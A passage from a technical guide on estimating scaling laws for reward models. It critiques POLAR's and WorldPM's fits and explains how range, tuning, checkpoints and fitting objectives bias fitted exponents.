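$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}\ \ (R^2=0.9886),\qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}\ \ (R^2=0.9912).$$

Neither equation has a floor.

The size fit is plotted in billions of parameters, but its equation takes $N$ in single parameters. With $N=1$ for the largest model, the equation gives a loss of 0.9, while the plotted losses lie between about 0.36 and 0.42. Counting single parameters gives 0.424 at 50 million and 0.373 at 1 billion, which matches the plot. The predicted loss therefore falls by 0.051 over this range, or about 3% per doubling. The constant 0.9 is printed to only one significant digit. If it is rounded, the true constant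 could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, which moves every predicted loss by up to 0.02 in either direction. So a reader can't use the printed equation to check a new measurement to within the differences that matter here.

The compute equation has a similar problem. Its axis is labeled "Flop/s-days", a unit equal to 86,400 operations, but the numbers only make sense as single operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 1B model on 54 billion tokens took about $3\times10^{20}$ operations. For that model, the compute equation gives a loss of 0.477 and the size equation gives 0.373. The gap is twice the total drop in loss across the model sizes, and the compute would have to be over a thousand times larger to close it. Different validation sets are one possible explanation, but the paper's account of the scaling runs doesn't address the discrepancy. The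 size equation is easier to interpret, so the rest of the example uses it.

### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose the losses at the two ends of the ladder are exactly 0.424 and 0.373. A power law, a log-linear curve and a power law with a floor of 0.30 can all pass through both points. In the fit with the floor, the loss above the floor has an exponent of 0.176, about four times the published exponent.

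| Curve | 50M | 224M (middle) | 1B | 7B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.373 | 0.343 | 0.307 |
| Log-linear | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.373 | 0.340 | 0.295 |
| Power law plus constant, floor 0.30 | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.332 |

At the middle of the ladder, the curves are within 0.0033 of each other. At 100 billion parameters, they differ by 0.037, nearly three-quarters of the improvement measured over the whole ladder.

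The floor of 0.30 is only an illustration, but the true floor must be above zero because two language models can write continuations that nobody could tell apart. Human disagreement doesn't contribute to the floor, since the team knows which model wrote each text. Of the 131 pretrained models in the pool, 78 were checkpoints from the training of a single model. If the draw was uniform, about 35% of pairs would be two checkpoints of that model. If those checkpoints wrote indistinguishable text, they alone would put the floor at $0.35\times0.693$, or about 0.24. Real checkpoints differ, so they contribute less, but other pairs from the same model family would raise the floor.

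### What an R² of 0.99 allows

R² is one minus the ratio of two sums of squares: the squared residuals, and the squared deviations of the measurements from their mean. To see what 0.9886 allows, assume that the five sizes are evenly spaced in log size and that the team fitted a straight line on log-log axes. The log of the loss falls by $0.0425\times\ln 20=0.127$ over the ladder, or 0.032 per step. The fitted values then have a sum of squares of $10\times0.032^2$, about 0.0101, and the residuals have

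$$0.0101\times\frac{1-0.9886}{0.9886}\approx 0.00012.$$

With five models, this R² allows a typical residual of 0.5%, or 0.0019 in the loss. That scatter is about as large as the gap between the power law and the curve with the floor, which differ by 0.0025 in the middle of the size range.

If the true curve had the floor of 0.30 and the team had measured all five losses exactly, a pure power law fitted to them would have an R² of 0.9965, higher than the published figure. If the true floor were 0.335, close to the 1B model's loss, the R² would still be 0.989, but the power law would predict a loss of 0.305 at 100 billion parameters, where the true loss would be 0.345. The published R² is therefore no evidence against a floor that the largest model has nearly reached.

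R² is easily high here because the loss falls at every step, so any curve that falls at roughly the right overall rate accounts for most of the variation around the mean, even if its shape is wrong. R² also depends on the range of model sizes. If the same five models had spanned a factor of 4 in size instead of 20, with the same scatter and exponent, R² would have dropped to 0.95, though the power law would be neither more nor less correct. R² is useful for rejecting badly wrong shapes, as in the test of rival curves by Aouad and colleagues, but it can't separate shapes that agree to within the noise.

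### What the larger models showed

The team went on to train POLAR models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, which might show whether the curve continued. The two did about equally well on preference tests, averaging 74.0% and 76.3% accuracy. The team then used each one to train four assistants by reinforcement learning and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks.

| Assistant | Score with the 1.8B reward model | Score with the 7B reward model | Difference |
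|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.71 | 56.33 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.35 | 60.90 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.55 | 70.47 | 1.92 |

Training with the larger reward model produced the better assistant every time, and the team thinks the preference tests failed to detect the larger model's advantage. However, one assistant accounts for more than half of the total difference.

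These results don't test the size equation, for three reasons. The 1.8B and 7B models were trained on about 17 and 67 times as many tokens as the scaling runs. They had also been fine-tuned on human rankings, which changes what the score measures. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8B model was right on only 66.3% of the preference tests. And neither preference accuracy nor an assistant's benchmark score is the loss in the equation. The connection between that loss and preference accuracy looks weak. A 7B model that skipped the policy-discrimination stage and was fine-tuned directly on human rankings scored 76.5% on the preference tests, slightly above the full version, but an InternLM3-8B assistant trained against it with reinforcement learning averaged 60.76, compared with 63.18 for the full version.

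A 7B model trained like the other five and scored on the same validation set would have tested the two fits. The power law predicts a validation loss of 0.343 for it, and the curve with a floor predicts 0.352. That difference is several times the typical residual. The team published the 7B model's training-loss curve but did not compare a validation loss with the equation's prediction.

### A rule for the range

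A ladder can reveal a floor only through the bend in the loss. Near the centre of the ladder, the expansion from the discussion of curve shapes gives

$$L\approx L_c-b\,u+\tfrac12\,b\alpha\,u^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the loss at the centre, $u$ is the log of the size relative to the centre, $b$ is the fall in loss per unit of $u$, and $\alpha$ is the exponent of the excess loss. A log-linear curve has no $u^2$ term. Take five sizes evenly spaced in log size, with the largest $R$ times the smallest, and call their losses $L_1$ to $L_5$. The combination

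$$2L_1-L_2-2L_3-L_4+2L_5$$

is zero for any straight line, whatever its level and slope. For the bent curve it equals $\tfrac{7}{16}\,b\alpha(\ln R)^2$. If each measured loss has an independent standard error $\sigma$, the combination has a standard error of $\sqrt{14}\,\sigma$. Dividing one by the other gives the number of standard errors by which the bend stands out:

$$z\approx 0.117\;\frac{b\,\alpha\,(\ln R)^2}{\sigma}.$$

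A comparison between a curve with a floor and a pure power law should use $\alpha-b/L_c$ in place of $\alpha$, because the pure power law already bends a little.

For the POLAR example with a floor of 0.30, $b$ is 0.0167, $\alpha-b/L_c$ is 0.134 and $(\ln 20)^2$ is 9.0. Allowing for the two constants in the fit, the published R² implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.0025. The bend is then 0.9 standard errors, far too small to detect. With the same noise, five sizes would need to span a factor of about 100, such as 50 million to 5 billion parameters, for the bend to reach two standard errors. Training four or five models at each of the original sizes and averaging their losses would also bring it to two standard errors, if the scatter is random from run to run.

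The range matters so much because $z$ grows with the square of $\ln R$. Widening the range from a factor of 20 to a factor of 400 doubles $\ln R$ and quadruples $z$, if the slope at the centre stays the same. Using ten sizes instead of five over the same range raises $z$ by only about a fifth.

The table shows how wide a range five sizes must span to reach $z=2$ against a log-linear curve. It assumes that the loss falls by 0.0075 per doubling, which is Bai and colleagues' half a point of accuracy per doubling, converted to loss using the ratio between the two in Lin and colleagues' results.

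| Standard error of each loss | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.0025 | 540 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.005 | 7,300 | 280 | 50 |

Variation between random seeds in Lin and colleagues' standard model is equivalent to about 0.0045 in the loss, so a developer with one run per size is near the bottom row. Requiring a bend of only two standard errors is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer already knows the noise from repeat runs. If the developer instead estimates the noise from the scatter of the same five points, they have so little information that the bend would have to exceed four standard errors.

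The fit also needs a minimum number of sizes. A power law plus a constant has three fitted constants, so it can pass exactly through any three losses that fall by sufficiently shrinking amounts, and three sizes provide no check on it. Each size beyond three adds one check. If the only goal is to detect a bend, the most efficient plan puts half of the runs at the middle size and a quarter at each end. However, that plan would miss a sudden break between those sizes, like the one Bai and colleagues suspected in their summary data.

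### A ladder that was wide enough

A study of video models shows what a wide ladder can do. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained models that generate driving footage. Their loss is a squared error, so it has nothing to do with preferences, but they published the measured loss at every size. They trained 72 models at 11 sizes from 1.6 million to 1.14 billion parameters, a factor of about 700, each on 10 million samples. They fitted the best loss at each size with a power law plus constant:

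$$L = 0.0595+0.1041\,N^{-0.2125}.$$

The paper calls $N$ the number of parameters, but the equation reproduces the losses only if $N$ is in millions.

The losses are public, so anyone can fit the simpler curves to them too. The table compares fits to all eleven model sizes with fits to the six largest, which span a factor of 18, from 63 million to 1.14 billion parameters. POLAR's models span almost the same factor.

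| Curve | R², six largest sizes | R², all eleven sizes | Prediction at 9B from all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 0.996 | 0.961 | 0.056 |
| Pure power law | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.066 |
| Power law plus constant | 0.996 (constants from all eleven) | 0.999 | 0.075 |

All three curves appear to fit the six largest sizes very well, with the pure power law best by a small margin. The curves are clearly distinguishable when fitted to all eleven sizes. By the rule above, the pure power law and the curve with a floor differ by about one standard error on the six largest sizes and by between seven and eight on all eleven.

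The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter model, eight times the size of the largest one in the fit, and reported a loss within 3.6% of the value predicted in advance. If the predicted value is the 0.075 in the table, the measured loss was between 0.072 and 0.077, and the pure power law was off by at least 8%. The 3.6% error could still be as large as a third of the predicted improvement from 1.14 billion to 9 billion parameters, which was only 0.008.

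Widening the range to include very small models helps only if the fitted curve's log-log slope can change with size. A pure power law fitted to all eleven sizes predicts 0.066 at 9 billion parameters. Fitted to only the six largest, it predicts 0.071, which is closer to the true value because the slope is shallower at sizes near 9 billion.

The next table compares these ladders with others from reward modelling.

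| Source | Scaled quantity | Points on the ladder | Smallest to largest | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Model size | 3 | 7B to 32B | 4.6 |
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | Model size | 5 | 50M to 1B | 20 |
| *WorldPM* | Model size | 3 | 1.5B to 72B | 48 |
| Aouad and colleagues | Comparisons | 10 | 600 to 300,000 | 500 |
| Besnier and colleagues | Model size (video) | 11 | 1.6M to 1.14B | 700 |
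| Bai and colleagues | Model size | 7 | 13M to 52B | 4,000 |

Of the three reward-model ladders with at least five sizes or datasets, only POLAR's spans less than a 50-fold range. Bai and colleagues' ladder should have been wide enough to show a bend in the loss with an exponent of 0.25, even with noisy single runs. However, they fitted accuracy instead of loss, so their published formula doesn't show whether the loss bent.

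Their ladder could start at 13 million parameters because Anthropic trained its own small language models. A developer who relies on a public family may have nothing below about half a billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues' Qwen3 judges span a factor of 23. Extending a ladder downwards takes much less compute than extending it upwards, but very small models may not follow the curve. Gao and colleagues left two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters out of their ladder because their accuracy was near chance. That was reasonable, but it means the fitted trend doesn't show where the usable range begins.

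### The data axis

The same rule applies to the number of comparisons, but the useful range begins only above the near-chance threshold, which Gao and colleagues put at about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models didn't need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to pass it, although the team notes that this contradicts some of its other internal findings and may be an artifact of the set-up. The threshold also appeared in the true reward gained by optimising against these models, so it was not just a failure of the loss to measure useful learning. Their data runs up to 90,000 training comparisons, so the usable range spans only a factor of 45.

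Including the flat part in the fit wastes a few runs and, worse, can cancel the bend that reveals the floor. Suppose the loss stays at 0.693 up to 2,000 comparisons and then falls toward a floor of 0.50, with an exponent of 0.3. Measured at every doubling from 2,000 to 128,000, the loss drops by 0.036 at the first doubling and by only 0.013 at the last, so the curve is clearly flattening. If we add runs at 500 and 1,000 comparisons, both with a loss of 0.693, the best quadratic fit to all nine points is almost a straight line and even curves very slightly the other way. A log-linear curve then appears to be the right choice, but extrapolating it soon gives losses below the floor.

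A developer should therefore find the threshold first, with a few runs on small datasets, and then fit only dataset sizes clearly above it. The 2,000 figure comes from GPT-3-series models, so it may not carry over to other recipes. Aouad and colleagues started at 600 comparisons, with newer base models and a larger judge. They spaced ten dataset sizes evenly in $\sqrt{\log M}$, which puts about three of them at or below 2,000. Their curves for exact labels still fit well over the whole range, which suggests their set-up had no sharp threshold, at least in the true reward.

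The data axis should count distinct comparisons. Besnier and colleagues count every sample the model sees, including repeats, which works for their video models. With the total number of samples fixed, cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though the model saw the same clips close to 200 times. They suggest that repeats help because the training method adds fresh random noise to a clip on each pass. A comparison, however, has the same two responses and the same label every time. When Gao and colleagues trained with repeated passes, the true reward after optimisation did not change, so counting repeats would have stretched their axis by a factor of four without adding any range.

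## Keeping the training recipe comparable across sizes

Models in a scaling study usually differ in more than size. If the other differences change the loss, their effects will look like effects of size in the fitted curve. The safest approach is to tune every size with the same care, because a developer who later trains a larger model will tune that one as well. Using the same settings for every size takes less tuning and can give similar results, but it requires checking those settings at the smallest and largest sizes.

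### How a tuning penalty changes the exponent

Take five models evenly spaced in log size, the largest $R$ times the smallest. Suppose that poor tuning raises their losses by fractions $\delta_1$ to $\delta_5$ above what good tuning would give. A pure power law fitted as a straight line on log-log axes then has an exponent that is too large by about

$$\Delta\alpha\approx\frac{2(\delta_1-\delta_5)+(\delta_2-\delta_4)}{2.5\,\ln R}.$$

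Over a 20-fold range of model sizes, a training recipe that raises only the smallest model's loss by 2% adds about 0.005 to the fitted exponent. A series of models with a true exponent of 0.037 would appear to have one of 0.0425, which happens to be POLAR's published value. The fitted curve would then predict a loss 1.4% too low at seven times the largest measured size and 2.8% too low at a hundred times.

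The table shows how much the exponent changes under several patterns of penalty, assuming the well-tuned losses follow an exact power law. A residual is the gap between a measured loss and the fitted curve.

| Penalty, smallest to largest model (%) | Change in exponent | Residuals, smallest to largest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.0053 | +0.8, −0.8, −0.4, 0, +0.4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | −0.0053 | +0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.8, +0.8 |
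| 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | +0.0067 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | +0.0067 | +0.25, −0.13, −0.25, −0.13, +0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | +0.25, −0.13, −0.25, −0.13, +0.25 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.1, 2 | −0.0067 | +0.25, −0.13, −0.25, −0.13, +0.25 |

A training recipe that penalizes the smallest models makes the fitted curve too steep, and one that penalizes the largest makes it too flat. Both errors are hard to detect from the residuals. When the residuals have a visible pattern, they are high at both ends and low in the middle, but a loss floor produces the same pattern. A penalty that shrinks steadily with size leaves no residuals, and even the abrupt penalty on the smallest model gives an R² of 0.985.

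### Same settings or equally tuned settings

The bottom three rows of the table cover the common situation where every model trains with the same learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) but the best rate shifts steadily with size. The penalty then grows roughly with the square of the log distance between the shared rate and the model's best rate. The fitted exponent comes out too high if the shared rate suits the largest model, too low if it suits the smallest, and about right if it suits the middle size, with the same residuals in all three cases.

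Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, tested how learning-rate tuning affects a fitted pretraining law, using language models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The best learning rate was 0.004 for their smallest models and 0.001 for their largest. They fitted the law to models with the learning rate tuned separately for each combination of size and data, then to models that all used the same rate. The fitted laws differed dramatically. Using 0.001 for every model gave the lowest fitting error, even though that rate suited only the largest models, so a low fitting error does not show that the models were well tuned.

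A fit to models trained with identical settings predicts how a larger model would perform with those settings, not how it would perform if well tuned. Even that prediction can fail, because the mismatch between the settings and model size keeps growing outside the measured range. Suppose POLAR's five models had all used a learning rate that suited the largest, with the penalties in the fourth row of the table. The published curve predicts a loss of 0.307 at 100 billion parameters, but a model of that size would reach about 0.332 with the old learning rate and about 0.317 if well tuned. A fit to equally tuned models would have predicted the 0.317.

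Equal tuning means that each model is about equally close to its own best settings. Li and colleagues tried learning rates spaced no more than a factor of two apart, which leaves every model within a factor of about 1.4 of its best value, provided that value lies inside the range they tried. Developers can easily break this rule by running large sweeps on small models, where sweeps take little compute, and guessing the settings for the largest. This favors the small models and makes the curve too flat.

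### How tuning changed the pretraining laws

The disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's pretraining laws came largely from differences in training recipe. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one thing at a time until it reached Hoffmann's. It used over 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The exponent it reports measures how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget, not how fast the loss falls. Kaplan's team found 0.88 and Hoffmann's found 0.5. The table shows the results on one of the paper's two datasets, with each row adding to the one before except where noted.

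| Set-up | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Learning rate, batch size and one optimizer setting tuned by size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model, and at small compute budgets the best run length was close to that or shorter. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to finish warmup, which made the best model size seem to grow quickly with compute. Kaplan's fixed batch size (the amount of data averaged for each update) had a similar effect, because the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates.

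Hoffmann's team had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but matching the decay to each run's length moved the exponent by only 0.03. This change lowered the loss at every scale, and a change that helps all sizes equally shifts the curve down without changing its slope. The warmup and tuning fixes changed the scaling law because they lowered the loss mainly for small models.

R² was never below 0.993 at any step, including the steps where the exponent was far from its final value.

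### What WorldPM kept fixed

*WorldPM* trained all three of its model sizes with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a batch of about 10,000 comparisons and 1,536 updates. The learning rate warmed up over the first tenth of training and then stayed constant. Two ablations in the appendix support these choices, but both used only the 7B model.

The team tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ on the 7B model. Performance stayed about the same, with $3\times10^{-6}$ slightly ahead. The team did not run this comparison at 1.5B or 72B. If the best rate fell with size as fast as in Li and colleagues' pretraining runs, it would be roughly $5\times10^{-6}$ at 1.5B and $1.5\times10^{-6}$ at 72B. Both are within the range where the 7B model's performance barely changed, so the learning rate is probably not a large source of error unless the 72B model is much more sensitive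 to it. Because the team chose the rate at the middle size, any error should affect the bend of the curve more than its slope.

The second ablation is less informative. The team compared batches of 2,500 to 40,000 comparisons, found that larger batches did better, and concluded that preference modelling benefits from a more accurate estimate of the loss at each update. But every run lasted 256 updates, so the smallest batch saw 640,000 comparisons and the largest about 10 million. The sixteenfold increase in data could equally explain the gain. To isolate the effect of batch size, the runs would have to use the same number of comparisons. A developer would also need the result at 1.5B and 72B before assuming that a single batch size doesn't favour some model sizes over others.

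### POLAR's tuning rules

The POLAR team in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* took the other approach and fitted formulas for the best settings. With $N$ the model's parameters, $D_p$ the tokens used to pretrain its starting checkpoint and $D_{rm}$ the tokens of reward-model training, the formulas are

$$\text{learning rate}=0.00023\,N^{0.011}D_p^{-0.67}D_{rm}^{0.34},\qquad \text{batch size}=31.9\,N^{0.069}D_{rm}^{0.53}.$$

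For the first formula, the team trained models with 100 million to 924 million parameters at learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and a batch size of 256. For each combination of $N$, $D_p$ and $D_{rm}$, they fitted a smooth curve to the loss and took its lowest point. They then searched batch sizes from 128 to 1,024, scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

Anyone reusing the formulas should check the units. The paper says that all three quantities are in millions, but for the 1.8B model this gives a learning rate of about $1.5\times10^{-6}$ and a batch size of about 79,000, whereas the team reports $1.4\times10^{-5}$ and 1,940. With parameters in millions and tokens in billions, the formulas give $1.4\times10^{-5}$ and about 2,020. The reported learning rate matches the formula without raising it in proportion to batch size, as the team did in its search.

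Model size hardly matters in these formulas. Over a 20-fold range of sizes with the same data, the best learning rate changes by 3% and the best batch size by 23%. If that holds for ordinary reward models, using the same settings at every size does little harm, provided the starting checkpoints and amount of data are also the same. The amount of data matters much more. Doubling the reward-model tokens raises the best learning rate by 26% and the best batch size by 44%.

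It is less clear how well tuned the five models behind POLAR's scaling law were. The team started its 1.8B and 7B models from pretrained InternLM2.5 checkpoints, but the paper doesn't say how it initialised the five models, which have 50 million to 1 billion parameters, or whether it set their learning rates with these formulas. The tuning search used pretrained checkpoints in a similar size range, so the five models may have started from pretrained checkpoints too. The 50-million-parameter model is the most likely to be badly tuned because it is half the size of the smallest model in the search, and a penalty from bad tuning there would raise the fitted exponent. The published R² is consistent with a penalty of about 1.7% on that model if nothing else scattered the points. This is a reason to sweep the settings again at 50 million parameters, which would take little compute, but it isn't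 evidence that the penalty exists.

### Starting checkpoints and data mixtures

Most developers start from public checkpoints, which usually differ in more than size. POLAR's 7B checkpoint had been pretrained on 4.0 trillion tokens and its 1.8B checkpoint on 2.5 trillion. By the team's formula, that difference alone lowers the best learning rate by 27%. The 7B model also had nearly four times as much reward-model training, so the gap between the two models reflects differences in size, pretraining and reward-model training. If larger checkpoints have had more or better pretraining, the fitted curve is too steep, and the residuals won't show the error when pretraining improves steadily with size.

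The fine-tuning experiments in *WorldPM* show how much the starting checkpoint can matter. The team fine-tuned models on HelpSteer2 from the ordinary Qwen2.5 checkpoints and repeated this from checkpoints first trained on the StackExchange comparisons. The table compares the accuracy of the two sets of models, all with style control.

| Test | Ordinary checkpoint, 7B → 72B | StackExchange checkpoint, 7B → 72B |
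|---|---|---|
| MATH | 71.0% → 69.9% | 71.6% → 77.2% |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 72.2% → 70.5% | 73.6% → 78.8% |
| RM-Bench code | 57.7% → 60.8% | 61.0% → 69.3% |

On the first two tests, a larger model does slightly worse from one starting point and more than five points better from the other. A developer who used the StackExchange checkpoint only for the 72B model would see a 6.2-point gain on MATH, from 71.0% to 77.2%, and might attribute all of it to model size.

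Changing the training comparisons has the same kind of effect. The same team also fine-tuned ordinary checkpoints on RLHFlow, a mixture of about 800,000 comparisons. On MATH, the 7B model reached 79.0% and the 72B model 79.4%. Going from 7B to 72B therefore changed the score by −1.1 points with HelpSteer2 and +0.4 with RLHFlow. A ladder that trained the 7B model on the smaller HelpSteer2 and the 72B model on RLHFlow would show a gain of 8.3 points. Someone might well choose this design, since it seems wasteful to train a large model on a small dataset.

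In a series of increasing dataset sizes, the mix of sources tends to change when the best source runs out. When the Qwen team tested which forum to use, 800,000 comparisons from StackExchange gave a 7B model 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Extending a StackExchange series with Reddit comparisons would probably flatten the curve from that point on, and a reader could mistake the flattening for a floor. Some changes in the mix matter less. Models trained on only the mathematics or only the programming section of StackExchange did about as well on the team's benchmarks as models trained on the whole site.

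If training switches to a better checkpoint or mixture partway up the ladder, the last model before the switch sits above the fitted curve and the first one after it sits below. With only five sizes, random variation between runs can produce the same pattern, so it is useful evidence mainly when the recipe records show a change at that point. The break that Bai and colleagues saw in their summary data is the kind of pattern worth checking against those records.

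### Epochs and early stopping

If every model trains for several epochs (passes through the training data) and the larger ones overfit sooner, the largest models' losses are too high, the curve flattens, and the residuals at the largest size are positive. Training every model for a single epoch, as in the main *WorldPM* runs, largely avoids the problem.

In its fine-tuning experiments, the Qwen team trained for at least two epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. This is a form of equal tuning, since each model stops near its own best point, but the rule has to be the same at all sizes. The lowest of several noisy losses is slightly too low on average, and the bias grows with the number of checkpoints. If a long run has 20 checkpoints and the others have 5, and the noise in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.002, the long run's selected loss will be about 0.0014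 lower from selection alone. Measuring the chosen checkpoint on separate test comparisons removes this advantage.

### Points from the middle of one run

Bai and colleagues compared dataset sizes using measurements taken partway through each run, rather than training a separate model to completion at each size. Porian and colleagues needed a separate run for each compute budget to test learning-rate decay, which roughly doubled the compute their experiments used.

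Measurements taken partway through a run are less reliable when the learning rate changes during it. If the rate decays toward zero at the end, only the final measurement benefits, so the last point falls below the curve and makes the fit too steep. Warmup causes a similar error at the start. In *WorldPM*, warmup takes the first tenth of the 1,536 updates, which is about 154 updates or 1.5 million comparisons, so any measurement before that point came from a model still in warmup. One of these is the 72B model's best result on Alpaca Eval, at 0.6 million comparisons or about 60 updates. A separate run on 0.6 million comparisons would have finished warmup long before the end, and might have done better or worse.

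A batch size and learning rate chosen for the full dataset are wrong for a small part of it. By POLAR's formulas, a run with one-sixteenth of the data should use a batch about 4.4 times smaller and a learning rate about 2.6 times lower. Early points on the curve therefore tend to have higher losses than well-tuned short runs would, which makes the curve too steep.

Points from the same run share a random seed and most of their training data, so their residuals are correlated over long stretches of training. POLAR fits validation loss against compute using measurements taken throughout the training of five models. However many points it includes, they come from only five independent runs, so its R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a good fit than it would be if each point came from a separate run. Li and colleagues compared fits to final checkpoints with fits that also included mid-training checkpoints,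 leaving out various amounts of early training. The added points sometimes made the fit more stable, but not reliably.

### Different model families on one curve

It is tempting to widen the range of model sizes by adding reward models released by other groups. The POLAR team ran two InternLM2 and two Skywork reward models through the same assistant-training test as its own. The table orders them by size and gives the average benchmark score of each resulting assistant.

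| Assistant | InternLM2, 7B | Skywork, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 57.82 | 57.92 | 58.09 | 58.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.06 | 49.22 | 47.70 | 49.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 57.04 | 56.15 | 57.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.29 | 66.08 | 65.25 | 66.64 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see scores rise steadily with size. In the other three rows the scores rise and fall, because the Skywork models do better than the InternLM2 models regardless of size. The InternLM2 models were trained on over 2.4 million comparisons and the Skywork models on 80,000 selected ones. The two Skywork models also have different base models, Llama 3.1 for the 8B and Gemma 2 for the 27B.

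Mixing model families can bend a curve in either direction, depending on which family supplies the largest models. A sign of this is that most of one family's points lie above the curve and most of the other's lie below. Fitting a shared slope with a separate level for each family is better than ignoring the difference, but estimating the slope this way takes at least two sizes per family.

### When the recipe has to change

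Sometimes the recipe has to change between sizes, for example because the largest model doesn't fit in memory at the usual batch size or because the next size up exists only in a newer model family. You can measure the effect of the change with overlap runs, in which the same size is trained under both recipes.

Suppose the two smallest of five models used an old recipe and the other three a new one that lowers the loss by 2%. Ignoring the change raises the exponent by about 0.008. The correction is to fit

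$$\ln L=c-\alpha\ln N+\gamma z,$$

where $z$ is 1 for models trained with the new recipe and 0 for the others, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the change. Without overlap runs, adding $\gamma$ doubles the standard error of the exponent, because only comparisons within each recipe say anything about size. Training the middle size under both recipes reduces the increase to about 60%. Training the second-smallest and middle sizes under both reduces it to about 20%, at the cost of two extra runs.

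This correction assumes that the change has the same proportional effect at every size, which the evidence above gives reason to doubt. Porian and colleagues' warmup and tuning fixes helped small models most, and the StackExchange checkpoint helped the 72B model much more than the 7B. Running both recipes at two sizes, as far apart as the budget allows, tests the assumption. One run per recipe at each size is rarely enough, though. With the noise implied by POLAR's fit, about 0.6% of the loss, the difference between the two measured effects has a standard error of about 1.3%. Four runs per recipe at each size would halve that.

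If the training recipe changed between sizes, a paper should report the loss at every point, the overlap losses under both recipes, and the exponent with and without the correction. For each point, it should also give the starting checkpoint and the data behind it, the learning rate, batch size and warmup, the number of updates and epochs, and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint. The range of settings tried at each size matters as much as the settings chosen, because a best value at the edge of the range suggests that a better one lies outside it. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described the training set-up, but only 17 released their measured scores or checkpoints. Without the scores, a reader can't drop a suspect point and refit the curve to see how much the exponent moves.

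## Estimating the curve and testing its predictions

Fitting software adjusts the constants of a scaling curve until the curve passes close to the measured losses. When the models span a narrow range of sizes, very different constants can fit almost equally well, but the software returns only one set. A developer should therefore report the predictions of every curve that fits to within the noise, then test them on the largest models, which should be left out of the fit.

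### The fitting objective

The fitting objective is the rule for adding up the residuals. The usual choice comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. It takes the difference between the logs of the two losses, $z=\ln\hat L-\ln L$, and applies the Huber loss:

$$\text{Huber}_\delta(z)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 z^2 & |z|\le\delta\\ \delta\left(|z|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & |z|>\delta\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\delta=0.001.$$

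Small misses count by their square and large ones only in proportion, so one failed run can't dominate the fit.

Taking logs makes a 1% error count equally at every loss. This hardly matters for reward models, whose losses span a narrow range. On a ladder that falls from 0.58 to 0.52, squared log residuals give the last point only 24% more weight than the first, while squared raw residuals weight them equally.

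The threshold $\delta$ matters more. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a residual of 0.1%, but the scatter in POLAR's fit was about 0.6% of the loss and the seed-to-seed variation in Lin and colleagues' runs was about 0.9%. Nearly every residual would then fall in the linear part of the Huber loss, so the fit would in effect minimise the sum of absolute errors. Such a fit usually passes exactly through as many points as the curve has constants. A power law plus constant has three, so with five points the curve would usually fit the noise in three of them exactly. Plain squared residuals, or a threshold near 1%, suit a reward-model ladder better.

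Many papers take logs and fit a straight line to avoid using an optimiser. Li and colleagues advise against this because taking logs changes the error distribution. A floor $E$ makes the problem worse because the line must be fitted to $\ln(L-E)$. If the floor is 0.50, an error of 0.002 in the loss is 2.5% of the excess loss at $L = 0.581$ but 9.5% at $L = 0.521$. An unweighted fit weights these two points equally, although the second has about 15 times the variance on the log scale.

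If some model sizes have more training runs than others, the objective should divide each squared residual by the variance of that point. With run-to-run variance $s^2$ and $k$ runs, the variance of the average is $s^2/k$, so a size with four runs gets four times the weight of a size with one. Sampling error in the test set mostly doesn't belong in the weights, because a shared test set moves all the losses up or down together. Weighting has a drawback when the curve has the wrong shape. Developers usually repeat runs of the small models, so the weights pull the curve toward the sizes farthest from the one being predicted. Fitting the curve both with and without weights shows whether they change the prediction.

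### Optimisers and starting values

The objective can have several local minima, so the answer depends on where the search starts. To fit a curve in both model size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues combine five starting values for $\ln E$, six for the log of each coefficient and five for each exponent, which gives 4,500 starting points. They run L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, from each one and keep the best result.

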